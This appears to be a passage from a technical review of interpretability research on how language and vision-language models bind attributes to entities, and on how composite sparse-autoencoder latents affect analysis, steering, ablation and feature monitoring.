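
| Text | First group | Second group | Third group | Fourth group | Question about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | Tim |
| alternative | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | Ann |

They copied the activation at the last token of the alternative text into the original, at a layer just before the model retrieves its answer. If the activation means "second group", the model should answer "jam". If it means "Ann's group", the model should answer "ale", and if it is a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie". If copying has no effect, the answer remains "tea".

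With 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer near the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Its errors mostly fell on neighbouring groups. The lexical and pointer mechanisms were more precise and accounted for more of the answers in the middle. A formula that combined all three mechanisms predicted the model's distribution over answers with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all groups as equally likely.

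The pointer mechanism is useful because attention can only look backwards. In "Tim loves tea", information about "Tim" can reach "tea", but not the reverse. The model therefore can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a "Tim" token that contains information about tea. Instead, it uses a pointer to "Tim" stored at the "tea" token.

To check that this was a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the activation from a text whose answer didn't occur in the original. The model didn't give that answer, but it did when they copied the activation from one layer later, after retrieval.

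They found the same pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. When 10,000 tokens of filler separated the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened, and positional information nearly disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) locates two of these mechanisms more precisely, in separate subspaces where attention compares order and names.

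Texts often give several facts about each person, so a single tag per person isn't enough. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used passages that say where Sean and Jose were born and where each lives now. In Llama 3 8B, they could read two numbers from the activation at each city, one identifying the person and the other the relation. Plotted along two directions, the activations formed a rough grid, with people along one axis and relations along the other. Moving an activation from one cell to another changed the model's answers accordingly, while disturbing random directions had little effect.

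As with the coloured shapes, an SAE could represent this grid in two ways. A factored dictionary would have latents for "second person" and "current home", while a composite one would have a latent for each cell. If the grid were perfectly regular, each cell would just be the sum of its two coordinates. So even a mechanism that keeps pairs apart can produce composite latents, here for the tags.

### Binding in images

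Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, also use tags, but base them on location. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) had Qwen2-VL-7B complete a caption that described all but one of the objects in an image. At the last token, the middle layers represented the undescribed object's location, and later layers represented its colour and shape. In another task, they asked the model for the colour of one of four objects. When they swapped the location tags that attention uses to find that object and another, the model gave the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the pair.

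Errors became more common when objects shared features. One set of images contained all nine combinations of three colours and three shapes, like those in the SAE example. The model named the missing object correctly 89% of the time, compared with 99% when no two objects shared a colour or shape. With sixteen objects, these figures fell to 59% and 79%. Assouel and colleagues closed about half of the accuracy gap by replacing the location information with a cleaner version from the easier images.

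A dedicated feature for each combination should have made errors less likely when objects share a colour or shape. The errors therefore suggest that the model relies mainly on separate colour and shape features and location tags, although a model could have combination features and still fail to use them in this task.

The location information mostly comes from the vision encoder, the part that processes the image before the language model receives it. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, tested this in five models by swapping the activations of two squares between images. Swapping only the patches that contained the squares had no reliable effect. When they also swapped the strips of background around the squares, the answers switched. When they erased the order of the objects from the image, the language model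 could partly rebuild it as a backup.

They then strengthened the location signal in photographs that two small models had got wrong. This corrected 40% of Gemma 3 4B's errors and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions. They chose the strength separately for each photograph, which inflates these figures, but the gains persisted when they chose it using other data.

Location tags don't identify which patches make up an object. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) used a probe to classify whether two patches belonged to the same object. The probe correctly identified 97.5% of same-object pairs in objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% in objects of 64 or more. It was also worse at separating two objects of the same kind.

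### How many pairs can a model keep apart?

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured recall directly. They gave open models a list of names and tasks, added some distracting text, and asked for the task that belonged to one name. Their measure of capacity was the number of pairs at which recall fell halfway from its level for a single pair to chance. Among models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew roughly as

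$$K_{50} \propto N^{0.82}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, so doubling a model's size raised its capacity by about 77%.

In a coarser test of 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters, the median threshold was 3 pairs for models trained with pre-2023 methods and 16 for newer ones. Size alone didn't explain the difference. In the older Pythia family, the threshold stayed between 3 and 6 as models grew from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, so the figures don't indicate the limits of frontier models. It is also impossible to tell from recall alone which mechanism failed.

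Similar failures occur in more practical tasks. *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (2026) tests whether models can turn written descriptions into mathematical optimisation problems. On one type of problem, 86% of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's failures had the right structure but the wrong numbers. GPT-5 Nano solved every small transportation problem but only 32% of the large ones. The large problems also had much longer descriptions, so the number of pairs and the distance between them may both have contributed.

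### When is a "blue square" feature necessary?

The mechanisms differ in whether they give a pair its own direction.

| How the network stores two objects | Can it tell the two scenes apart? | Can a weighted sum with a threshold detect a blue square? |
|---|---|---|
| sum of features in one vector | no | no |
| tensor product, or a separate unit for each pair | yes | yes |
| one matrix per object | yes | no |
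| colour copied to the shape's token | yes | yes, at that token |
| binding IDs at separate tokens | yes | only after attention matches the tags |

Only the mechanism in the second row gives "blue square" a direction that isn't built from separate directions for "blue" and "square", so a composite latent may correctly describe the network in that case. If the network copies the colour to the shape's token, a "blue square" latent is accurate but unnecessary, because separate latents for "blue" and "square" would describe the same activation. With matrices or binding IDs, the network can answer questions about blue squares while representing the combination only when a question requires it, or not at all.

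The causal experiments suggest that networks use tags, names and pointers rather than a separate unit for each pair. But these experiments used arbitrary pairs that the model had to learn from the text or image it was given. Separate units would be least useful for such pairs, because a model can't have one ready for every person and every country they might live in.

Training data can also affect which solution a network learns. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers to continue patterns such as ABA and ABB, with arbitrary tokens in place of the letters. They exchanged the average activations for the roles "A" and "B" and counted how often the prediction switched. It never switched with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, switched 5% of the time with 100, and switched nearly every time with 500 or more. The networks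 with small vocabularies had learned solutions tied to particular tokens, although much longer training produced abstract roles in them too. In a separate task that paired entities with attributes, more varied data encouraged binding IDs, even in simple networks without attention.

With only nine coloured shapes, a network could easily give each its own unit, so toy datasets may make such units look more common than they are in language models. Dedicated features make more sense for combinations that recur and have consequences of their own, such as "Starbucks" or the digits 6 and 9 in a sum.

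## What happens to the active latents when concepts are combined?

If latents match features, making a description more specific should switch latents on without switching any off. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents that fire on "shovel" should also fire on "yellow shovel", along with some for "yellow". Bolik and colleagues tested this on artificial data and then on language models from four families. They compared which latents were active, not how strongly each fired.

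When concepts are combined, a composite latent can fire in place of the latents for the individual concepts. Suppose a dictionary has latents for "yellow", "shovel" and "yellow shovel", and the first two never fire when the third does. We would expect "yellow" and "shovel" to fire on a yellow shovel, but only "yellow shovel" does. Recall, the share of expected latents that fire, is then 0, and so is precision, the share of firing latents that we expected. If all three fired, recall would be 1 and precision 2/3.

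### The toy control

Bolik and colleagues first built activations from features with known, nearly perpendicular directions. Each feature was present on 20% of inputs, independently of the others and always with strength 1. They trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, then recorded which latents fired on each feature alone and then on each pair.

In 50 dimensions, with 10, 50 or 100 features, recall and precision were mostly between 0.8 and 1. The SAEs did worst with ten features and very few latents. Recall fell while precision stayed close to 1, so some expected latents did not activate on the pair, and no unexpected ones replaced them. Bolik and colleagues suspect the cause is tilted latents, which have mixed directions and can fall below the ReLU threshold when features combine.

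Sufficiently wide SAEs also passed in 1,000 dimensions, and with 5,000 features some passed despite having fewer latents than features. When the researchers took the feature directions from a real Gemma SAE, scores dipped at a width of about 200 and recovered at larger widths. High scores at the smallest widths may mean little, since a tiny dictionary can activate the same few latents on almost every input.

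So SAEs can behave as expected. But in this toy data the component features often occurred separately, whereas a word like "yellow" nearly always describes something. A harder control would include pairs of features that rarely occur separately.

### What an adjective does to a noun's latents

For the language models, Bolik and colleagues wrote 200 sequences of phrases, each starting with a bare noun and adding up to five compatible adjectives for properties such as colour, size and condition. They put every phrase into the sentence "This is a …" and recorded the active latents at the noun. If $F_0$ is the set for the bare noun and $F_k$ the set after $k$ adjectives, the share of lost latents is

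$$R_k = \frac{|F_0 \setminus F_k|}{|F_0|}$$

Adding adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the noun's latents. This share rose by roughly 20 percentage points from one adjective to five, and it was larger in deeper layers, where a single adjective switched off about half. Later adjectives also switched off latents that were active in the preceding phrase, but usually fewer than the first adjective did.

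Some turnover in active latents is normal when wording changes. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, compared 300 sentences with rewritten versions in Gemma 3 27B, using SAEs from the same public collection as Bolik and colleagues. Karne measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of latents active on both texts divided by the number active on at least one. If both texts activate the same number of latents, an index of $J$ means that a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of the original sentence's latents stayed active.

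| Second text | Mean Jaccard index | Latents lost, if sets are equal in size |
|---|---|---|
| same Serbian sentence in the other alphabet | 0.73 | 16% |
| English paraphrase of an English sentence | 0.63 | 23% |
| Russian paraphrase of an English sentence | 0.39 | 44% |
| unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 77% |

By this measure, the smallest losses in the adjective experiment are about as large as those from a paraphrase, while the losses in deep layers exceed those from translating and rewording a whole sentence. The comparison is rough because Karne recorded latents at a sentence's last token and used SAEs with only 10 to 20 latents active.

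The GPT-2 results provide little evidence for or against the expectation, because those SAEs use TopK and, as Bolik and colleagues point out, can't pass the test. If TopK allows 32 active latents and "yellow" adds eight new ones, eight of the noun's 32 latents (25%) must turn off, however well the dictionary matches the network.

### Near zero at the noun

A latent missing at one layer may have been active at an earlier one. To check, Bolik and colleagues took the SAE for the layer where a latent had disappeared and ran it on the activations of all preceding layers. In Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the latents lost in middle layers had been active at an earlier layer in the same phrase, usually on the noun itself. The share was lower for early and late layers. It peaked at 50% to 80% in the other Gemma models and GPT-2, stayed near 40% in Llama 3.1 8B, and reached about 80% in Mistral 7B, for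 which they had SAEs at only a few layers.

They conclude that the network still uses many of the lost properties, and that the SAE misses them because it is applied at a single point in the computation. That is plausible, though an SAE trained on one layer may be inaccurate on another. The figures would also be more informative if compared with the same figures for latents that stayed active.

The researchers then looked at each lost latent's pre-activation, the number its encoder computes before applying the threshold. A strongly negative value suggests that something in the activation vector opposes the latent, while a value near zero suggests that the vector no longer points in the latent's direction. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier were near zero at the noun, and few were negative. Bolik and colleagues take this to mean that the property was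 no longer present in the noun's activations, rather than that another property had suppressed it.

A pre-activation near zero doesn't rule out composites. An encoder needs only enough inhibition to silence a latent, so the latent's pre-activation can also be near zero when a pair latent takes over. In the encoder for Till's scheme, for example, the latent for "feature 1 alone" computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, so its pre-activation is exactly zero when both features have strength 1.

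The type of SAE also affects the result. For the Gemma SAEs, which use JumpReLU, Bolik and colleagues counted any value within $\theta$ of zero as near zero, where $\theta$ is the latent's threshold. A latent that had fallen just below its threshold therefore counted the same as one whose property was absent. For SAEs without learned thresholds, they used 0.1 instead of $\theta$.

Mistral showed the opposite pattern, with almost all of these latents negative. Its SAEs use a plain ReLU, so an inactive latent cannot be above zero, and the fixed cutoff of 0.1 may be small on their scale. In GPT-2, few latents fell into either category, so most of the lost latents probably had values above 0.1 but had fallen out of the top $k$.

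### Weighing the explanations

Bolik and colleagues did not test whether composite latents replace the latents for individual concepts, which would require examining the latents that appear when the adjective is added. If "yellow shovel" had its own latent, it should fire on yellow shovels but not on yellow buckets or red shovels, and the "shovel" latent should stop firing when it appears. This probably happens sometimes, but the losses look too large for it to be the main cause. The SAEs in the main results have about 60 to 150 active latents per token, so a 40% loss means 24 to 60 latents. A latent joining one colour to one object would account for only a couple of them.

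Absorption could deactivate more latents, since one specific latent can take over from several general ones. Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption is the main cause, because the Gemma SAEs showed the same broad trends as the others despite being trained with the Matryoshka method, which reduces absorption. This evidence also counts against composites to the extent that Matryoshka training discourages them. But only the Gemma SAEs used this method, so the comparison can't separate its effect from differences between language models. Training both kinds of SAE on the same model would be a more convincing test.

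Interference is a third possible cause. Latent directions aren't exactly perpendicular, so adding "yellow" might push the activation slightly away from some of the directions for "shovel". Bolik and colleagues simulated this by adding up to 2,000 randomly chosen decoder directions, with random weights, to a noun's activation and rescaling the result to the activation's original length. In the Gemma models, positive weights produced losses of a realistic size in some layers, but these were mainly early and middle layers, whereas real losses grow with depth. In the other models, positive, negative and mixed weights all caused heavy losses, although the real losses were similar across models. The researchers conclude that interference may contribute but can't be the whole cause.

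The simulation is also an odd substitute for an adjective, because adding many directions with positive weights mostly adds whatever those directions have in common. With 1,500 directions and weights between 0 and 10, a mean decoder direction with a length of only 0.03 would contribute as much as all the random variation around it. The positive test may therefore have pushed every noun in much the same direction.

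A simpler possibility is that many of the lost latents were only weakly active. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, checked which latents in TopK SAEs on GPT-2 stayed on when a text was paraphrased. Of the active latents closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but reduced a rarely active latent's chance of staying on from 64.5% to 49.7%. Bolik and colleagues counted every latent equally, so a noun could lose half of its latents and still keep most of its activation. Weighting each latent by its activation would show how much of the loss comes from weakly active latents.

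Weakly active latents may also be harder for people to interpret. Bolik and colleagues found that lost latents had slightly lower interpretability scores than those that stayed active, though the difference was small compared with the variation within each group. Latents that are easy to interpret can also be unreliable. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested latents on newly written texts similar to those that usually activate them. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on at most half of these texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

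The dictionary may also handle new combinations badly. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* describes SAEs trained on some pairs of concepts and tested on a pair left out of training. They often failed to identify which concepts were present. Replacing the encoder with a slower method that solves for the best code on each input didn't fix this, because the SAEs had learned the wrong directions. The same method worked almost perfectly with the true dictionary.

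Poor generalisation should cause the largest losses on unusual phrases such as "purple apple", whereas composites should cause the largest losses on familiar ones such as "red apple", because a dictionary is most likely to have a latent for a common pair. Sorting the 200 sequences by how often each phrase occurs in text would be an easy way to compare the two explanations.

Finally, the network may represent a described object differently from a bare noun. In "This is a shovel", the noun follows an article, but once adjectives are added, it follows an adjective. Latents that depend on the preceding word or the type of phrase would probably change. This would explain why the first adjective has the largest effect, which none of the other accounts clearly predicts. It would also mean that the original expectation was too simple and that even a perfect dictionary would lose latents. My best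 guess is that the loss comes from a mixture of real change in the representation and barely active latents, but the experiment can't show how much each contributes.

### Echo features

The adjective's latents raise a separate problem, because attention has to carry "yellow" from its own token to the noun and may change the direction that represents it. The latent that fires at "shovel" would then differ from the one that fires at "yellow", even if both stand for the same colour.

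*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* works out what a dictionary would find in this case, using matrix binding, which marks an item's role by multiplying its vector by a fixed matrix. Suppose there are $m$ features with directions $v_1, \dots, v_m$, and an activation holds two items:

$$z = x + Ay$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are independent sums of features, each present with probability $1/m$, and $A$ is a random rotation. If $y$ contains feature $i$, then $z$ contains $Av_i$. In a space of many dimensions, a random rotation sends $v_i$ to a direction nearly perpendicular to all the originals, with a typical cosine of about 0.04 in 768 dimensions. So $z$ looks exactly like a sparse sum of $2m$ unrelated features:

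$$v_1, \dots, v_m,\; Av_1, \dots, Av_m$$

A good SAE should find all $2m$ directions. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features, because each $Av_i$ repeats a concept that already has a direction. Lists of three items would give $3m$ latents. In a tree where each left or right branch applies its own matrix, a feature three levels down could have eight directions.

The latent for $Av_{\text{red}}$ differs geometrically from a composite of "red" and "second", though someone inspecting it might reasonably call it one because it fires when the second item is red. If the network marked roles by adding a vector, with $p_1$ for the first item and $p_2$ for the second, a composite latent would point along $v_{\text{red}} + p_2$. The table gives the cosines between latents, assuming all the underlying directions are perpendicular and equally long.

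| Pair of latents | Role added as a vector | Role applied as a matrix |
|---|---|---|
| "red, first" and "red, second" | 0.5 | about 0 |
| "red, second" and "blue, second" | 0.5 | about 0 |

When roles are added to features, $m + 2$ latents could replace the $2m$ composites, and a meta-SAE could find the shared parts. Echo features have no shared parts, but they are connected by the matrix $A$. One could estimate $A$ from about as many known pairs $(v_i, Av_i)$ as the space has dimensions, then check the estimate on other pairs. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* notes that knowing these matrices would make a large catalogue of latents much easier to organise.

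We don't yet know whether real networks produce clean echoes. Attention heads usually have low-rank matrices, which discard part of what they copy. These matrices may also be close to the identity, which would leave $v_i$ and $Av_i$ similar enough to share a latent. The derivation also assumes that the two items are independent, but neighbouring words often share a topic, so a feature and its echo may occur together often enough for an SAE to merge them.

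### Additive parts that an SAE still misses

An SAE may recover neither the parts nor the whole, even when a network combines the parts by simple addition. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) describes a two-layer transformer trained on facts like "Alice lives in Paris". At each fact, the network stores an "address" made from the person and the relation, and a later layer matches this address against the question. Adding one vector per person and one per relation explained 99.8% of the variance in the addresses, so the network hardly used interaction terms.

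*Investigating Relational Composition*, a participant's account of the same project, reports results for SAEs with 1,024 latents, eight of them active at a time. That was enough for either a factored dictionary or one latent for each of the 1,000 addresses. Where the network first computed the address, the best latent for each person had an average F1 score of 0.585, and the best for each relation averaged 0.778. One step later, after the network had added the answer to the same vector, latents identified the answer well (0.958) but full addresses poorly (0.195). Linear probes read the full address perfectly in both places.

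Every address contains both a person and a relation, so the parts never occur alone, a condition that favours composites in other toy models. But the SAE didn't learn clean composites either, as the low score for full addresses shows. One possible reason is that it was allowed up to eight active latents for an address with only two parts. Too high an L0 also produced mixed latents in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments.

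### Order stored in activation sizes

Counting active latents ignores how strongly each one is active, which can also carry information. *Order by Scale* (2025) reports an example in a small transformer that has to copy two items in order. The network stores the items as a weighted sum and uses their relative weights to record which came first, rather than using a separate matrix for each position.

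Suppose the first item gets a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.4. "Red, blue" is then $0.8\,v_{\text{red}} + 0.4\,v_{\text{blue}}$, and "blue, red" has the weights reversed. A factored dictionary activates the same two latents on both, so the Jaccard index between the two sets of active latents is 1 even though the order is reversed. A single latent halfway between red and blue loses the order but misses only 10% of the activation's squared length. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations well and still lose the order, which the task depends on.

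Composite latents could preserve the order if there were two for each pair, one weighted more towards red and the other more towards blue. With 100 items, that would take 9,900 latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026) shows that SAEs trained on this kind of network can preserve the order with fewer latents. In one SAE, a single latent's activation had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the network attended to the first item than to the second. For 98% of the latents, the correlation was below 0.004 in absolute value.

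Scaling that one latent made the network swap the two items in 49.8% of all outputs, and in 77.8% of those where the latent was active. Since scaling an inactive latent does nothing, it must have been active on about 64% of inputs. The swaps show that the network's output depends on how strongly the latent is active, which a label based only on when it fires would leave out. The evidence comes from a toy task, and *Order by Scale* leaves the search for the same mechanism in large language models to future work.

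## What goes wrong when a composite latent is used to steer or ablate?

Researchers steer a network by adding a multiple of a decoder direction to its activations while it runs, and they ablate a latent by subtracting its contribution. Both methods rely on the direction containing only the property researchers want to change, but a "blue square" direction contains both a color and a shape.

In the earlier example of three colours and three shapes, suppose the feature directions are perpendicular and have length one, and the network represents each object as the sum of its colour and shape directions. The "blue square" latent's direction also has length one, so adding $\alpha$ times it adds $0.71\alpha$ of "blue" and $0.71\alpha$ of "square". Giving a red circle a full unit of blue requires $\alpha = 1.41$, which also adds a full unit of square. The activation then contains red, blue, circle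 and square. With a factored dictionary, subtracting "red" and adding "blue" turns the red circle into a blue circle.

Steering with all three blue latents at once reduces the problem, because raising "blue" by 1 then raises each of the three shapes by only 1/3. This equal rise may do little harm if later layers only compare the shapes with one another.

Subtracting one composite from another removes the problem completely:

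$$d_{\text{blue circle}} - d_{\text{red circle}} = \frac{a_{\text{blue}} - a_{\text{red}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The shape cancels, so this vector recolours red objects of any shape. A composite dictionary therefore still contains the information needed for a clean edit, but no single latent does. In a real dictionary, the hard part is finding two latents that differ in exactly one property.

None of this is a problem for someone who wants to add blue squares. If the network has an interaction term for blue squares, the composite direction may work better than the separate directions for "blue" and "square".

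### Removing "blue" and watching for it

Because a composite dictionary has no "blue" latent, removing the colour blue requires ablating "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle", which also removes the shape of every blue object.

The damage depends on how the latents are ablated. Setting a latent to zero affects only the inputs on which it fires. Another common method projects the latent's direction out of every activation, whether or not the latent is active. Subtracting one of the three blue directions from another leaves only a difference in shape, such as square minus circle, so projecting out all three also erases shape information for red and green objects.

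| Ablation | What remains of a blue square | What remains of a red square |
|---|---|---|
| set the factored "blue" latent to zero | square | red and square |
| set the three composite blue latents to zero | nothing | red and square |
| project out the three composite blue directions | nothing | red, 1/4 of each shape, and −1/4 of blue |

The last entry is the same for a red circle and a red triangle, so later layers can't tell the three apart.

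Monitoring has a related problem. A monitor for "blue" has to track all three latents, and it can miss blue triangles if the dictionary has no latent for them, perhaps because they are rare. Lowering the threshold for "blue square" doesn't help, because a blue triangle and a red square both have a projection of 0.71 onto its direction. Adding the projections onto "blue square" and "blue circle" works here, since the total is 1.41 for a blue triangle and 0.71 for a red square, but it requires reading the activations directly instead of checking which latents fire.

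### Moving Tokyo to France

An early online version of the meta-SAE work, from 2024, includes a small test of whether decomposing latents allows more precise edits. The researchers tried to change what GPT-2 Small predicts about the country, continent, language and currency of Tokyo. Their SAE with 49,152 latents had one latent for Tokyo and another for Paris. When they set the Tokyo latent to zero and activated the Paris latent, all four predictions changed to those for Paris.

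A meta-SAE described Tokyo with four meta-latents and Paris with five. Removing three of Tokyo's meta-latents and adding one from Paris changed the language to French and the currency to the euro but left the country and continent unchanged. Ordinary SAE latents had not allowed an edit this selective.

The test is encouraging but weak. The researchers found the successful edits by trying every combination of meta-latents. Since the two cities share at least one meta-latent, there were up to $2^8 = 256$ combinations, but only 14 ways to change some of the four attributes and not others. Some of the successes may be luck. Some were also marginal, and one edit moved Tokyo to France using a meta-latent for words ending in "-us", which the researchers found unsatisfying. They didn't measure how the edits affected the rest of the model's behaviour.

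The meta-SAE of Leask and colleagues is also lossy, so rebuilding the Tokyo direction changes it even if none of its meta-latents are edited. A useful control would be to rebuild the direction from all four of its own meta-latents and check that the model's answers stay the same.

### Swapping names in a sentence

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) makes a more systematic comparison by studying how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". In this task, called indirect object identification, the correct answer is the name that occurs only once.

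They described each sentence by three attributes: the name to predict, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. For each value of an attribute, they averaged the activations over sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. Adding a sentence's three vectors to the overall average gave a good approximation of its activation. To change Mary to another name, they subtracted Mary's vector from the activation and added the other name's.

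The researchers compared SAEs against this supervised dictionary. An SAE edit could remove one latent and add another. The edit counted as accurate if the model then predicted the same word as it did when the researchers inserted the activation from a sentence whose attribute had actually been changed.

SAEs with an L1 penalty were markedly worse than the supervised vectors, even when trained on sentences from the task, and those trained on general web text were worse still. TopK SAEs with three active latents came close to the supervised vectors. They did best when the researchers chose the latents that brought the activation closest to its target, rather than those that best detected the attribute.

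A composite dictionary could cheat on this test. If it had one latent for each combination of the three attributes, swapping two latents would replace the whole reconstruction and always produce the right answer. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. They gave latent $i$ the weight

$$\frac{f_i\, d_i \cdot (\hat{x} - b_d)}{\lVert \hat{x} - b_d \rVert^2}$$

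For a blue square, the "blue" latent in a factored dictionary has a weight of 1/2, while the "blue square" latent in a composite dictionary has a weight of 1. An accurate edit that removes a weight of 1 therefore doesn't show that the dictionary has separated color from shape.

Composite latents also rank low when researchers score latents by how well they detect a single attribute. As a detector of "blue", the "blue square" latent has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 1/3, for an F1 score of 0.5. With ten shapes, the F1 score falls to 0.18.

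The SAEs in this study probably didn't learn complete combinations, which would have taken about 100,000 latents. Makelov and colleagues thought they most resembled a dictionary of "or" latents, each of which responds to any name in a small group, with the groups overlapping. Several of these latents together represent one name, so swapping a single pair of latents changes the name only partly, and the poor edits are weak evidence about conjunctions.

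Another of their supervised dictionaries, a better example of composition, combines each name with its position, using one vector for "Mary, in first place" and another for "Mary, in second place". Changing a name still takes one swap, but changing the order takes two, because each name's vector also encodes its position. Reconstructions from the separate attributes explained between 91% and 100% of the variance in reconstructions from the combined ones, depending on the part of the network, so the two dictionaries describe nearly the same activations but make different edits easy.

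Makelov and colleagues tried two other tasks. In the first, GPT-2 Small had to complete the final year of an event with a number later than its starting year. Swapping two latents reproduced the effect of a changed starting year in 90% of cases, compared with 38% with no edit. In the second, a 33-million-parameter model was given a story about a child who loved an animal and a sport, ending with "really loved both". After an edit with supervised vectors, the model ranked the new animal above the other animals in 73% of cases, close to the 77% achieved by inserting the real activation. It still ranked the correct sport highest in 83% of cases. Swapping between two and eight TopK latents didn't achieve the full effect. So changing one property may take many latents, even in an SAE that needs few to reconstruct an activation.

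### When the effects of latents do not add up

Steering often involves several latents at once. If each latent had a fixed effect on the model's behaviour, adding the individual effects would predict the combined effect. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how accurately it does.

For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents and removed different subsets of them, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. They then recorded a behavioural score $g(S)$ for each retained subset $S$, such as how strongly the model preferred the correct verb form. An additive model predicts this score as

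$$a(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

The additivity residual is the share of the variance in $g$ that the best additive model leaves unexplained:

$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{\min_a \mathbb{E}\big[(g(S) - a(S))^2\big]}{\text{Var}\,[g(S)]}$$

The residual is the best additive model's mean squared error divided by the variance of the score, so it is 0 if the effects add up. Suppose the score is 1 when both "blue" and "square" are present and 0 otherwise, and all four combinations are equally likely. The best additive model predicts −1/4 with neither feature, 1/4 with one and 3/4 with both. Its mean squared error is 1/16 and the variance is 3/16, so the residual is 1/3.

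A composite dictionary would have a residual of 0 in this example, because its single "blue square" latent is either present or absent. The factored dictionary has a higher residual even if it correctly describes the activations. So a low residual doesn't show that latents are atomic.

A high residual doesn't show that the latents are composite, either. Ma and colleagues prove that the residual is zero for any dictionary if, over the activations tested, the rest of the network computes the behavioural score as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Interactions between latents therefore come from nonlinear steps in later layers. In eight of nine comparisons, the residual was lower in a late layer than in an early one. For example, when Mistral 7B had to copy a name, the residual fell from 0.18 at layer 8 to 0.02 at layer 24. Randomly chosen coordinates showed the same decline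 in eight of nine cases, so much of the decline probably occurs because less computation remains after a late layer.

In the main experiment, Ma and colleagues tested six behaviours in each of three models. For each prompt, they tested 384 subsets, fitting the additive model to 256 and evaluating it on the other 128. For comparison, they rotated the 16 contributions into 16 mixtures with the same total and span. The SAE latents had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 settings, but the margin varied widely.

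| Setting | SAE latents | Rotated mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, choosing a gendered pronoun | 0.024 | 0.141 |
| Mistral 7B, matching verb to subject | 0.022 | 0.120 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing numbers | 0.063 | 0.178 |
| Gemma 3 4B, indirect object identification | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Mistral 7B, comparing numbers | 0.065 | 0.066 |

This is good evidence that SAE latents are better units for predicting combined effects than arbitrary mixtures. But the experiment doesn't compare composite latents with their parts, because the rotation always turns 16 contributions into 16 others, whereas separating a composite would turn one contribution into two.

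Adding a term for every pair of latents improved the predictions in all 18 settings. Ma and colleagues measured rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores on subsets they hadn't used for fitting, and found that it rose from 0.978 to 0.996 on average. An equal number of randomly chosen three-way terms worked less well.

Interactions between pairs mattered more for steering. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama 3.1 8B and tested 1,024 combinations on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Adding pairwise terms to the additive model raised rank fidelity from 0.587 to 0.779 and lowered the residual from 0.642 to 0.389. These figures measure how well one can predict which combinations will help, not how much the steering itself improves.

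The gain was also uneven across subjects. Rank fidelity rose from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but fell from 0.51 to 0.42 in law, and it fell in four of the 14 subjects. With only 100 questions per subject, some of this variation is probably noise. Each of the 16 directions acted at a different layer, so an early intervention could change the activations that a later one acted on. Such interactions can occur whether or not any latent is composite.

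### Why a good predictor can be a poor control

Someone who wants to change a property often starts with the latent that best detects it. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* collects several reports in which the best direction for predicting a behaviour differed from the best one for controlling it, and calls this a predict/control discrepancy.

Wattenberg and Viégas show how the discrepancy could arise from echo features. Suppose a layer adds a transformed copy of the preceding token's vector to each token:

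$$t_i' = t_i + A\,t_{i-1}$$

Let $v_{\text{tox}}$ be the direction for toxic content. If researchers train a probe only on the last token of each prompt, and that token is usually a harmless function word, the probe may learn $Av_{\text{tox}}$, which detects toxicity in the preceding word. Subtracting this direction leaves $v_{\text{tox}}$ in place, although the current word's toxicity may matter more for what comes next. The best intervention would probably subtract $c_1 v_{\text{tox}} + c_2 A v_{\text{tox}}$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ differ and researchers would have to find them by experiment. Wattenberg and Viégas call this analysis speculative.

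A composite latent can reliably indicate a feature without being able to steer that feature alone. When a "blue square" latent fires, the object is certainly blue, but adding the latent's direction also changes the shape. More generally, examples of text that activate a latent show only what its encoder responds to, while steering uses only its decoder direction.

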